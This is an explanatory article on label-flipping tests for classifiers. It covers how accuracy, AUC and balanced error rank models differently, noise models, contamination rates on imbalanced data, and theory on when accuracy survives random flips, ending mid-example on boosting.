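# Testing classifiers with randomly flipped training labels: what accuracy, AUC and worst-case measures show

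## Classifiers, their scores and the two standard measures

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, or scans into diseased or healthy. Most classifiers learn from examples that somebody has already labeled, and some of those labels are wrong, which researchers call label noise. To find out how much these errors harm a classifier, researchers often add more on purpose by switching a fixed share of the training labels at random. They then train the classifier again and test it on cases whose labels they trust. The result depends a good deal on how they measure performance, and the two usual measures, accuracy and the area under the ROC curve (AUC), can lead to opposite conclusions about the same classifier.

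### From labelled examples to a yes or no

A classifier learns from a training set of examples, each of which pairs some features (words, pixel values, a blood pressure reading) with a label that names its class. It is then tested on a test set of examples not used in training, so that it cannot do well by memorizing them. A binary classifier chooses between two classes, called positive and negative by convention. The positive class is usually the one people are looking for, such as a disease.

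Nearly every binary classifier computes a number for each case, called the score, and compares it with a cut-off, called the threshold. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of guessing the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. Of all rules that use only the ring count, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the textbook's data predicts male for up to eight rings and female for nine or more. The ring count is the score and nine is the threshold. This rule is only somewhat better than guessing, because the two sexes have similar ring counts. A neural network computes its score with a far longer calculation, often producing a number between 0 and 1 that represents a probability, and then compares it with a threshold in the same way.

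During training, a loss function grades each score against its label and returns a penalty. The obvious loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, but it gives a training algorithm little guidance, because a small change in a score, such as from 0.30 to 0.31, doesn't affect the loss unless the score crosses the threshold. Engineers therefore use a smooth substitute. According to *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021), the logistic loss is a common choice. When the score is a probability, this loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the labelled class. For a case with a positive label, the loss is 0.11 at a score of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01.

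The standard training method, empirical risk minimization, chooses the settings that minimize the average loss over the training set, often with an added penalty on large settings. Wrong labels count the same as right ones in that average. If the classifier scores a truly positive case 0.99 but the case is labeled negative, the loss is 4.6 and training pushes the score down.

### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of test cases that a classifier puts in the right class at one threshold. It counts two kinds of mistake together. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the classifier marks positive, and the false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that it marks negative. Balanced error is the average of these two rates, so both classes have equal weight even if one has far fewer cases.

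If two of ten cases are positive, a classifier that marks everything negative gets eight right, for an accuracy of 0.8. Its false positive rate is 0 and its false negative rate is 1, so its balanced error is 0.5, no better than tossing a coin. As positives become rarer, its accuracy rises but its balanced error stays at 0.5. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) note in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* that under severe imbalance, such a classifier can have almost no error while having learned nothing from the data.

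Real data can be that imbalanced. *Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025), a benchmark of label noise, uses 15 datasets, one of which has more than 1.1 million records for predicting sepsis. Just over 1% of those records are positive. A classifier that marked every patient free of sepsis would reach about 99% accuracy, so the benchmark reports AUC as well as accuracy.

### The ROC curve and AUC

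Accuracy measures a classifier at one threshold, while the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve covers all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate (the share of positive cases that the classifier catches) against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. It starts at the bottom left corner of a square, where the classifier labels every case negative, and ends at the top right, where it labels every case positive. AUC is the area under this curve. It is 1 if some threshold separates the classes perfectly, and 0.5 if the score carries no information about the class.

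AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, with ties counting half. This interpretation is easier to reason with than the area under the curve. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained the equivalence for radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, drawing on earlier work in signal detection.

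The ten cases show why the two readings agree. Two positives and eight negatives make sixteen positive-negative pairs. As the threshold falls, the curve rises by one half when it passes a positive case and moves right by one eighth when it passes a negative one. These steps divide the square into sixteen equal tiles, one per pair, and a tile lies under the curve exactly when the positive case in its pair has the higher score. Where positives and negatives tie, the curve runs diagonally across their tiles, and half of the tiles' combined area lies under it.

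Here are three classifiers on those ten cases, all with a threshold of 0.5.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of the two positives | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.95, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.55 |
| Scores of the eight negatives | 0.10 for all | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 |
| Accuracy | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Balanced error | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.0625 |
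| AUC | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9375 |

Classifier A marks everything negative. All sixteen pairs tie, so its AUC is 0.5. Classifier B scores both positives above every negative, so its AUC is 1, but six of the eight negatives score above the 0.5 threshold and its accuracy is half of A's. Raising B's threshold to 0.85 would classify all ten cases correctly. Classifier C gives one negative a score of 0.60, which is above both the threshold and the weaker positive's score, so it gets one case in ten and one pair in sixteen wrong. From best to worst, the order is C, A, B by accuracy; B, C, A by AUC; and C, B, A by balanced error.

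An example from Hanley and McNeil shows that two cut-offs can have the same accuracy but produce different kinds of error. One reader rated 109 CT scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Comparing the ratings in all 2,958 normal-abnormal pairs gives an AUC of 0.893, which is exactly the area under the curve drawn through the ratings. If the top two ratings count as abnormal, the reader raises 13 false alarms and misses 7 abnormal scans. If only the top rating counts, there are 2 false alarms and 18 misses. Both cut-offs give 20 mistakes and an accuracy of 0.82, but the second misses 11 more abnormal scans. The paper also gives the AUC a standard error of 0.032, so on a test set of this size a change of 0.01 or 0.02 can be due to chance.

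### When the scores move and the order does not

As with Classifier B, the scores of real classifiers often shift up or down together while their order stays the same. In *RadSight* (2026), a study of AI models that read radiology images, one model was right on 96.45% of negative cases but only 30.38% of positive ones, which gives high accuracy when most cases are negative. The researchers then rebuilt the training set with one positive for every negative. Across diseases, the share of positive cases that the model got right changed by a median of 51.2 percentage points, while the median change in AUC was 0.5 points.

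Conversely, AUC can stay high for a model nobody could use. ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, had an AUC of 0.91 on 894 women. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change its AUC. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% to decide on advanced surgery. No woman would reach that threshold with these smaller probabilities, and accuracy would fall to 51%, the share of women whose tumours were benign.

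Van Calster and colleagues also see problems with accuracy. It weighs the two kinds of mistake equally, whereas a threshold of 10% implies that missing a malignant tumour is nine times as bad as operating needlessly on a benign one. They show that at any threshold other than 0.5 or the share of positives in the population, a model with wrong probabilities can have better expected accuracy than a model with the true ones. They recommend reporting AUC with a check of the probabilities themselves and a measure that accounts for how bad each mistake is.

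### What both measures leave out

Accuracy depends only on which side of a single threshold each case's score falls, while AUC depends on how the scores are ordered within every positive-negative pair. Reordering cases on the same side of the threshold can therefore lower AUC without changing accuracy, and shifting all the scores by the same amount can sharply lower accuracy without changing AUC.

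Neither measure depends on how wrong a score is. If the score of classifier C's one misplaced negative rises from 0.60 to 0.89, the classifier rates this healthy patient almost as likely to have the disease as its highest-scoring positive case, which is at 0.90. Accuracy is still 0.9 and AUC is still 0.9375, because the negative was already over the threshold and above the weaker positive. The logistic loss on that case rises from 0.92 to 2.21. AUC drops to 0.875 only when the score passes 0.90, and accuracy still does not change.

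*LxCIM* (2025), which proposes a new ranking measure, divides existing measures into those that use only the final yes or no, such as accuracy, those that use the order of the scores, such as AUC, and those that treat the scores as probabilities. Neither accuracy nor AUC takes the size of a mistake into account, which is somewhat odd because the loss used to train the classifiers penalizes a confident mistake more than a narrow one. Measures that do take it into account can rank the same models in yet another order.

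### Why real labels are wrong

Mislabelled data matters largely because it is not rare, and its causes are ordinary. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a clerk who mistypes whether a customer will repay a line of credit. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, add tired or inattentive annotators, vague guidelines, partly subjective questions, and crowd workers without expertise. Programs that produce labels also make mistakes.

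*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports an unusually thorough count of label errors in RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents into 16 types, such as letters, invoices and resumes. The dataset's 400,000 pages come from an archive of tobacco litigation that lawyers had indexed for their own purposes, and its makers never published definitions of the types. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every page against criteria that the project wrote, and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong.

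That figure combines three problems. In 3.84% of the pages, the label was wrong and another type fitted, which is the kind of error that random flips simulate. Another 5.17% fitted none of the types, and 1.49% fitted more than one. The errors also clustered: 31% of the pages labelled as letters had a bad label, against 1.5% of the resumes, and most of the letters that the team could relabel turned out to be memos. An earlier check of 16,000 sampled pages had given a slightly lower figure. Software that detects label errors is of limited help here, because a model trained on these labels also learns the mistaken convention.

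Datasets with only two classes are no cleaner. Nahum and colleagues checked 160 examples from each of four datasets that record whether a text agrees with its source. Between 6.2% and 21.2% of the labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. The true rates may be higher, because the two experts reviewed only the labels that a group of language models disputed, and so would have missed any error that the models shared with the original annotators. When the models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, the experts also judged it wrong over two-thirds of the time, so letting the models overwrite labels unchecked would have fixed many errors but added some new ones.

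## How a label-flipping test is run and what it does to the labels

Label errors in real data are hard to study directly because someone must first check the labels to find which are wrong, which took two years for RVL-CDIP. In a label-flipping test, the researcher adds the errors and so knows where they are.

### The procedure

On a dataset with two classes, the usual test runs as follows.

1. Split the data at random into a training set and a test set. If the models have settings to tune, hold back part of the training set as a validation set.
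2. Train each model on the original labels and score it on the test set. These scores are the baseline.
3. Pick a flip rate ρ, the probability that a training label switches to the wrong class. For each training case, draw a random number between 0 and 1 and switch the label if the number is below ρ. Leave the features alone.
4. Train each model again from scratch on the flipped labels.
5. Score the new models on the test set, whose labels nobody has touched, and record every measure of interest, such as accuracy and AUC.
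6. Go back to step 3, or to step 1 for a new split as well, and repeat with fresh random numbers. Average the results and note how much they vary.
7. Do all this for several values of ρ and plot each measure against ρ.

Jackson and colleagues used flip rates of 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%. Higher rates are unnecessary with two classes, because flipping 60% of the labels is the same as swapping the class names and flipping 40%.

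The test labels have to stay clean because wrong ones distort the score of even an excellent classifier. *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise* (Frénay and Verleysen, 2014), a survey of the field, gives the example of a spam filter that misclassifies 0.5% of emails. If 6% of the test labels were wrong, its measured error rate would be between 5.5% and 6.5%, depending on whether the filter and the labels are wrong on the same emails. Flipping the test labels too would therefore make it hard to tell how much of a change in the score came from training on wrong labels and how much came from testing against them.

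### Why flip at random and at a fixed rate

Flipping labels at random at a set rate has practical advantages, though real errors are rarely this regular. The researcher controls one quantity, the flip rate, and knows the original label of every case. The flips also don't depend on the classifier being tested, so no classifier gets errors chosen to hurt it, as it would if an attacker picked the flips.

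*Analysing the Noise Model Error for Realistic Noisy Label Data* (2021) points out that the method assumes the original labels are correct. If 10% of them were already wrong, a flip rate of 0.1 would produce 18% wrong labels, not 20%, because one in ten of the wrong labels would flip back to the right class. The left end of the plot, marked ρ = 0, would then represent 10% noise. This is plausible, given the error rates that Nahum and colleagues found in real datasets.

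Angluin and Laird (1988) also developed a theory of learning from randomly flipped labels in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. They imagined a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by sight while colleagues search every traveller's luggage. Sometimes the searchers miss contraband or blame a traveller for someone else's. In their model, each label is wrong with the same probability, independently of the others, which is what step 3 produces.

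They then worked out how often a candidate rule disagrees with such labels. Say the rule gives the wrong answer on a share d of cases. It disagrees with the label when the rule is wrong and the label right, which has probability d(1 − ρ), or when the rule is right and the label wrong, which has probability (1 − d)ρ. The total is

ρ + d(1 − 2ρ).

A perfect rule (d = 0) disagrees with a share ρ of the noisy labels. As long as ρ is below one half, any worse rule disagrees more often, so with enough examples the rule that disagrees least with the noisy labels is close to the best one.

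The number of examples that is enough depends on the gap d(1 − 2ρ), which shrinks as the flip rate ρ approaches one half and is zero at one half, where the labels carry no information. In Angluin and Laird's analysis, this number grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ρ)², so raising the flip rate from 0.1 to 0.4 multiplies it by 16.

Angluin and Laird contrast random flips with a harsher model, in which an adversary replaces a share of the examples with whatever would mislead the learner most. For a wide range of problems, no algorithm can reliably get its error down to 5% if the adversary controls 5% of the examples. Random flips are mild by comparison, and a classifier's tolerance for them doesn't show how well it would handle an adversary. A decade later, Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, described the random-flip model as a common set-up for experiments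 as well as a subject for theorists.

### What a single rate hides

Some researchers test only one flip rate, which saves much computing. *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness* (Sáez, Luengo and Herrera, 2015) compared two older kinds of classifier on 32 datasets: C4.5, which builds a decision tree, and a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between classes. The SVM had the higher average accuracy with the original labels (82.24% against 81.28%), but C4.5 had the higher average when 10% of the training labels were changed (80.37% against 78.50%).

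The better classifier therefore depends on the flip rate, and the two averages must cross somewhere between 0 and 10%. If both fell in a straight line, they would cross at about 3.4%, but measurements at only two rates can't establish whether they do. Someone who expects 3% of the labels to be wrong would need averages at rates in between to choose a classifier.

The size of the drop can also be misleading. On one of the 32 datasets, where the task is to distinguish eleven vowel sounds, the SVM fell from 99.33% to 87.11% while C4.5 fell only from 78.59% to 74.91%, but the SVM was still 12 points ahead on the noisy data. Sáez and colleagues note that a classifier that guesses at random on balanced data would keep its 50% at every noise level and look perfectly robust. Plotting the actual values, starting from the clean baseline, avoids this problem.

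*On classifier behavior in the presence of mislabeling noise* (Mirylenka, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2016) describes accuracy as an S-shaped function of the ratio of correct to mislabelled training cases, and studies this relationship on 10 synthetic and 31 real datasets. Two classifiers can have the same accuracy at a flip rate of ρ = 0.2 while one is still on the flat upper part of its curve and the other is halfway down the slope, so only results at neighbouring rates would show the difference.

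The far end of the curve, ρ = 0.5, is a useful check because a model's AUC there should average 0.5 over many draws. If the average stays well above that, the true labels are probably leaking into training.

### Choices that change the result

Two tests that both report "10% noise" can differ in several ways.

The researcher may flip each label independently, as in step 3, or change an exact number of labels, as Sáez and colleagues did. With independent flips, the number varies from draw to draw. In a training set of 1,000 cases at ρ = 0.1, most draws flip between 81 and 119 labels. In a set of a million, the variation is negligible. Even when the total is exact, the number of flips in each class varies. If 50 of the 1,000 cases are positive, five positives flip on average, but anything from one to nine is common with either method. To remove that variation, the researcher has to fix the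 number of flips in each class.

The stated noise rate can differ from the share of labels that end up wrong. The experiments in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels* (2020) include a "flip" scheme, which always changes the chosen label, and a "uniform" scheme, which replaces it with a class picked at random from all classes, including the original. With two classes, half of the uniform replacements change nothing, so a stated rate of 40% produces 20% wrong labels. The difference between the two schemes shrinks as the number of classes grows.

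The comparison is fairer if every model trains on the same flipped labels. If each model has its own draw, one may lose two of its 50 positives and another eight, so the comparison partly measures luck. A single shared draw can still happen to suit one model, so the safest design shares the flips within each repeat and redraws them for the next. To link the flips across rates, the tester can give each training case one random number between 0 and 1 per repeat and flip its label at every rate above that number. Cases flipped at 0.1 then stay flipped at 0.2, which makes the curve of performance against flip rate smoother.

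Tuning causes more trouble. Most models have settings that the researcher chooses before training, such as how heavily to penalize large weights or when to stop. Researchers normally try several and keep whichever does best on the validation set, whose labels may be clean or flipped. If the validation labels are flipped, Angluin and Laird's formula applies again, and any true difference in accuracy between two settings shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ρ. At ρ = 0.3, a setting that is really 2 points better looks only 0.8 points better, a difference that chance variation in a small validation set can easily hide.

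Researchers have handled this in different ways:

- In *Epoch-wise label attacks for robustness against label noise* (2019), a study of medical data, the flips affect only the training labels, and clean validation labels decide which version of the model to keep.
- In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023), which studies datasets with many wrong labels, the validation set comes out of the noisy training data, so the tuning relies on noisy labels too.
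- The experiments in *Learning under Temporal Label Noise* (2024) use the same settings for every method, because a clean validation set would have to come out of the test data or from cleaning labels by hand.

The way a model's settings are chosen affects the results. Most methods in *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* did better when they were tuned with clean validation labels rather than noisy ones, although the main findings held either way. Jackson and colleagues found a bigger effect for FT Transformer, a neural network for tables of data. Between 0 and 30% noise, its accuracy dropped by 0.8% with the best settings but by 2.22%, nearly three times as much, on average over all the settings they tried.

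Tuning a model's settings on clean validation labels shows how well it can do for someone who has a small trusted set of labels, while tuning on flipped labels is closer to the situation of someone who has only noisy data. Keeping the settings fixed takes the least computation, but it puts a model at a disadvantage if its best settings change with the noise. Frénay and Verleysen thought the best penalty on large weights in logistic regression would change in this way, and they called choosing settings under label noise an important open question.

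The last choice is how many times to repeat the test. Sáez and colleagues ran five rounds of five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, so every average rests on 25 trained models. If a model's AUC has a standard deviation of 0.02 from one draw to the next, the average of five independent repeats has a standard error of about 0.009, and the average of a hundred has one of 0.002. Differences of 0.01 between models are common, and five repeats are too few to measure them reliably. Redrawing the split as well as the flips keeps the results from depending on a single test set, which may be small or unusually easy.

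### Symmetric, class-conditional and feature-dependent noise

So far every label has had the same chance of flipping, which is called symmetric noise. A clerk would produce it by mistyping one entry in fifty at random. Frénay and Verleysen call it "noisy completely at random", or NCAR. With more than two classes, they describe it as flipping a biased coin to decide whether the label is wrong, then rolling a fair die to choose which wrong label to use.

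In class-conditional noise, the probability of a flip depends on the true class: ρ+ for positives and ρ− for negatives. Frénay and Verleysen call this "noisy at random" (NAR), a slightly misleading name because one class can have many more errors than the other. They mention medical studies that compare patients with healthy controls. Doctors may confirm the patients' diagnoses with a biopsy, but a biopsy is too invasive for the controls, so their labels come from a weaker test and are less reliable.

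With this kind of noise, a low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in one class. Suppose that 5% of cases are positive, ρ+ is 0.9 and ρ− is zero. Only 4.5% of all labels are wrong, but 90% of the positive cases are mislabeled.

Feature-dependent noise varies with a case's features, and often with its class too. Frénay and Verleysen call it "noisy not at random", or NNAR. Speech recognition software, for instance, makes more mistakes on words that sound alike. Errors may also be more common near the boundary between classes, or among unusual cases that experts have rarely seen. Jackson and colleagues suggest that records of high blood pressure may be less reliable for people in poor areas, who see doctors less often. A classifier can learn the pattern in such errors, which makes them more dangerous than random flips.

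Symmetric noise is the special case of class-conditional noise where ρ+ = ρ−, and class-conditional noise is the special case of feature-dependent noise where the features don't affect the chance of a flip. Terms vary between papers. For example, *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) uses "label dependent" for class-conditional noise and "instance dependent" for feature-dependent noise.

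Most experiments that add label noise use the symmetric kind, which is the easiest to produce. Frénay and Verleysen wrote in 2014 that nobody knew whether it was also the most realistic. The RVL-CDIP count showed many wrong labels among the letters and hardly any among the resumes, which suggests that symmetric noise is not the most realistic kind for at least some datasets.

### What the same rate does to a rare class

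Symmetric noise flips every label with the same probability, but when the classes differ in size, a larger share of the cases labelled as the smaller class end up mislabelled. With 50 positive and 950 negative training cases and a flip rate of 0.1, on average 5 positives become labelled negative and 95 negatives become labelled positive. Of the 140 cases then labelled positive, 45 are actually positive and 95 are actually negative, so about 68% are mislabelled. Of the 860 cases labelled negative, only 5 are mislabelled, or about 0.6%.

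These two shares are the contamination rates. The first, α, is the share of cases labelled positive that are truly negative, here 95/140 = 0.679. The second, β, is the share of cases labelled negative that are truly positive, here 5/860 = 0.006. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, give the general formulas. If π is the true share of positives, the share after flipping is

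π′ = (1 − ρ+)π + ρ−(1 − π),

and the contamination rates are

α = (1 − π)ρ− / π′ and β = πρ+ / (1 − π′).

If the 1,000 cases were split evenly between positives and negatives, 50 would flip in each direction and both contamination rates would be 0.1, the same as the flip rate. The table gives the results for four shares of positives, all at ρ = 0.1. The last share is from the sepsis dataset that Jackson and colleagues used.

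| True share of positives | Cases labelled positive, per 1,000 | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10% | 180 | 0.500 | 0.012 |
| 5% | 140 | 0.679 | 0.006 |
| 1.2% | 110 | 0.901 | 0.001 |

When the flip rate equals the share of positives, half of the positive labels are wrong, and above that rate most are wrong. In the sepsis data, nine out of ten patients labelled as having sepsis would not have it. To lower α to 0.1 with 5% positives, the researcher would have to set ρ to about 0.006, or six flips per 1,000 cases instead of a hundred.

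A classifier learns from the differences between the two labelled groups, which depend on how much larger the share of true positives is in the group labelled positive. With balanced classes, true positives make up 90% of that group and 10% of the other, a difference of 80 points. With 5% positives, the shares are 32% and 0.6%, a difference of about 32 points. Menon and colleagues note that when α + β = 1, the two groups have the same make-up, so a classifier can learn nothing from the labels.

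Flipping also changes how common the rare class appears to be. Frénay and Verleysen cite a case in which 10% of people truly belong to the minority class and 5% of test results are wrong. The minority class then appears to make up 14% of people, an overestimate of 40%. In the 1,000-case example, the rare class's apparent share rises from 5% to 14%, nearly three times its true share.

The same thing can happen inside subgroups of the data, even though the flips don't depend on group membership. Jackson and colleagues measured the gap in a classifier's error rates between colleges with many veterans among their students and other colleges. When they flipped 30% of the labels, the gap for an SVM nearly doubled, from 0.065 to 0.124. They suggest that a subgroup with few positives loses more of its signal than one with many. But on a dataset of hospital readmissions, flipping 30% of the labels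 slightly narrowed the gap between racial groups.

A flipping test and an audit of real labels usually report different kinds of rate. Auditors usually group cases by the label they carry, so they report a contamination rate, like the figure for letters in RVL-CDIP. In the 1,000-case example, an auditor would find that two-thirds of the positive labels were wrong, although only one label in ten had flipped.

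## Why accuracy often survives random flips, and when it fails

A classifier often does surprisingly well on accuracy even when two out of three positive labels in its training data are wrong, as in the example with 5% positives and a flip rate of 0.1. The flips don't change which classifier has the highest possible accuracy. Whether a real model gets close to that classifier depends on the amount of data, the kind of model, the loss function and the kind of noise.

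### What flips do to the class probability

The class probability η is the true probability that a case with given features is positive. If 90 of every 100 patients with a certain set of test results have a disease, η is 0.9 for every patient with those results. The Bayes classifier marks a case positive when η is above one half and negative when it is below, which gives the highest accuracy possible from the features alone.

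After symmetric noise, a case can carry a positive label in two ways. Either it is truly positive and its label stayed put, which has probability (1 − ρ)η, or it is truly negative and its label flipped, which has probability ρ(1 − η). The class probability in the flipped labels is the sum:

η′ = (1 − ρ)η + ρ(1 − η) = (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

η′ − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(η − ½).

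When ρ is below one half, 1 − 2ρ is positive, so flips move class probabilities towards one half but never across it. This means η′ is above one half exactly when η is.

| True class probability η | η′ at ρ = 0.1 | η′ at ρ = 0.3 | η′ at ρ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

This explains how a classifier can still be accurate when most of the positive labels are wrong. In the example, 95 of the 950 negative cases are labelled positive, but these errors are scattered at random. About nine in ten negative cases of any particular kind therefore still have the right label, so a classifier that compares similar cases can still learn to label them negative.

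In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) uses Angluin and Laird's formula to show that flips also preserve the expected order of all the other candidate rules, even when none of them is perfect.

On imbalanced data, accuracy can stay high even when flipped labels make a model miss every positive, because marking every case negative already scores well. If 5% of cases are positive, a model that is 97% accurate when trained on clean labels can stop detecting positives entirely and lose only two points.

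### More than two classes

A classifier can tolerate far more label noise when there are more classes. Suppose there are ten classes and 80% of the labels are wrong, spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. Each example then has a 20% chance of keeping its correct label and only an 8.9% chance of getting any particular wrong one, so the correct label is still the most common.

The best classifier stays the same as long as the right label is more common than each wrong one. With c classes, this stops being true when the share of wrong labels reaches (c − 1)/c, which *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Kucer and colleagues, 2022) calls the tipping point. The tipping point is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand.

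The tipping point is lower if the wrong labels are concentrated in a few classes. Oyen and colleagues define the spread, s, as the number of wrong classes that each class's labels can flip to, and put the tipping point at s/(s + 1). If every mislabelled cat becomes a dog, s is 1 and the tipping point is 50%, however many other classes there are. With s = 5, it is about 83%.

That lower figure assumes the features leave little doubt about the true class. Suppose an ambiguous case has probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for three classes, and 30% of each class's labels flip to the next class in the list, with the last flipping to the first. The probabilities in the flipped labels are then 0.355, 0.365 and 0.28, so the second class becomes the most likely even though only 30% of the labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues proved that symmetric noise is the only kind that preserves the best classifier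 for every possible dataset. When the features fully determine the class, the best classifier also survives flip rates that vary from case to case, as long as the right label remains the most common one for each case.

### Why ignoring the noise can be nearly optimal

If flipped labels don't change which classifier is best, the simplest response is to ignore the flips and pick the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the noisy training labels. Zhu and colleagues call this noise-ignorant empirical risk minimization (NI-ERM). They proved that no other method can give a much better guarantee.

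Their analysis measures, for each case, how much of the evidence about its class the noisy labels retain. With two classes this relative signal strength is (η′ − ½)/(η − ½), or zero if the noise has pushed the class probability across one half. For symmetric noise it is 1 − 2ρ for every case. Now let ε be the share of cases whose signal strength is no higher than some level κ. The clean error of NI-ERM exceeds the best possible error, on average, by at most about

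ε + (1/κ)√(V/n),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here n is the number of training examples and V measures the flexibility of the family of classifiers. With two classes, V is the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way.

They also proved that, with two classes, no method that sees only the noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below roughly ε/2 + (1/κ)√(1/n). This limit has nearly the same form as the guarantee for NI-ERM, so NI-ERM's guarantee is close to the best possible. The limit concerns the worst case, so another method may well do better on a particular dataset.

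For symmetric noise, ε is zero and κ can be as high as 1 − 2ρ, so the excess error approaches zero as the training set grows. At ρ = 0.3, the bound is 2.5 times as large as it would be without flips, and returning it to that level would take 6.25 times as many examples.

The result depends on a few conditions:

- The training examples are independent draws from the same source.
- The family of classifiers includes the best one for the noisy labels.
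- Training really finds the classifier with the fewest mistakes, rather than the one with the lowest value of some smoother loss.

Zhu and colleagues tried the idea on photographs that people had mislabelled, which is a harder test than random flips. A pretrained network, DINOv2, turns each image into a list of features without using any labels, and a plain logistic regression then learns the classes from the noisy labels. CIFAR-10N is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, labelled by human annotators. With its worst set of labels, 40% of which are wrong, the method got 95.71% of the test images right, slightly behind the 96.34% of ProMix, a specialised method for noisy labels. With four cleaner sets of labels, it scored between 98.65% and 98.80%, about a point ahead of ProMix. On CIFAR-100N, which has a hundred classes, it scored 83.17% and ProMix scored 73.79%.

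Much of that lead probably comes from the quality of DINOv2's features rather than from ignoring the noise. The experiment also goes beyond what the theory covers, because logistic regression doesn't minimize the number of mistakes. But it shows that a simple classifier with good features can tolerate a lot of human error without any correction. One reason is that the correct label is usually still the most common one. Zhu and colleagues estimated that even in the worst set of labels, this was untrue for only about 4% of the images.

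Later theory has sharpened the guarantees for learning from noisy labels in general. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026) studies problems in which few cases have a class probability near one half. For decades, the best proven upper bound on the number of examples these problems require, which came from minimizing mistakes, exceeded the best lower bound by a logarithmic factor. The paper closes this gap with a new upper bound.

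### Too little data, and memorized labels

These results describe the best possible classifier, which a model approaches only with enough data. The flips leave the threshold in place but move the class probabilities closer to it. At ρ = 0.45, a case with a true probability of 0.9 of being positive is labeled positive only 54% of the time, and distinguishing 54% from 50% takes a great many similar cases.

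Diochnos gives a version of Angluin and Laird's bound on how many training examples are enough when labels are randomly flipped. If a learner chooses among a million candidate rules, one of which is perfect, about 22,000 examples are enough at a flip rate of 0.1 to give 95% confidence that the chosen rule has a true error below 5%. The number rises to 88,000 at a flip rate of 0.3 and 1.4 million at 0.45. Real problems often need far fewer.

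A simpler model shows what happens when training data are scarce. Suppose a classifier labels each new case by a majority vote among the most similar training cases. Suppose also that these neighbours all truly belong to the same class as the new case, so every error comes from the flips. The table gives the chance that the vote is wrong.

| Number of neighbours | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
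| 1 | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 16.3% | 31.7% |
| 25 | below 0.1% | 1.7% | 15.4% |

A flip rate of 0.1 or even 0.3 barely affects the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses 25 neighbours. A classifier that uses only one neighbour has in effect memorized the training set. It copies a single label, so its error rate equals the flip rate.

Large neural networks can also fit every training label, right or wrong, because they have enough adjustable settings. The bound for NI-ERM is uninformative for such networks. If a family of classifiers can fit any labelling of the n training cases, its VC dimension V is at least n, so the term √(V/n) is at least 1.

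Zhu and colleagues saw this in their own experiments. A ResNet-50, a common image network, lost accuracy steadily as they flipped more of the CIFAR-10 labels, while the accuracy of simple classifiers on pretrained features barely changed. The accuracy of a linear model on the raw pixels also stayed level, but it was poor from the start.

Oyen and colleagues found a similar contrast. On artificial data, with points scattered in a plane and 100 training points per class, a small network kept its accuracy until roughly the predicted tipping point. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 lost accuracy well before its tipping point. When labels could flip to any of five similar classes, its accuracy was 80.8% with 20% of the labels wrong and 66.9% with 40% wrong, although the tipping point for this noise is 83%.

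With the same noise, CleanLab, which removes training examples it identifies as mislabelled, reached 88.9% and 86.7%, so the labels still held information that the network had failed to use. Beyond the tipping point, when 60% of each class's labels flipped to a single wrong class, CleanLab scored 21.7%, below the untreated network's 35.3%, presumably because it now treated the wrong label as correct. Oyen and colleagues state that their theory covers only the best possible classifier.

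### When the loss and the model don't fit together

Models that are too flexible can fail by memorizing flipped labels, but models that are too rigid can also fail. The guarantees above assume that training minimizes the number of mistakes, whereas most training minimizes a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss. This substitute usually works well with clean labels, but with flipped labels it can make a simple model perform badly.

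Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved this with a dataset of only four cases. Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simpler ones, adding one at each step to reduce a loss. Their example has two simple classifiers, each reporting one of a case's two features, x₁ and x₂. The score is therefore α₁x₁ + α₂x₂, where training sets the weights α₁ and α₂, and the threshold is zero.

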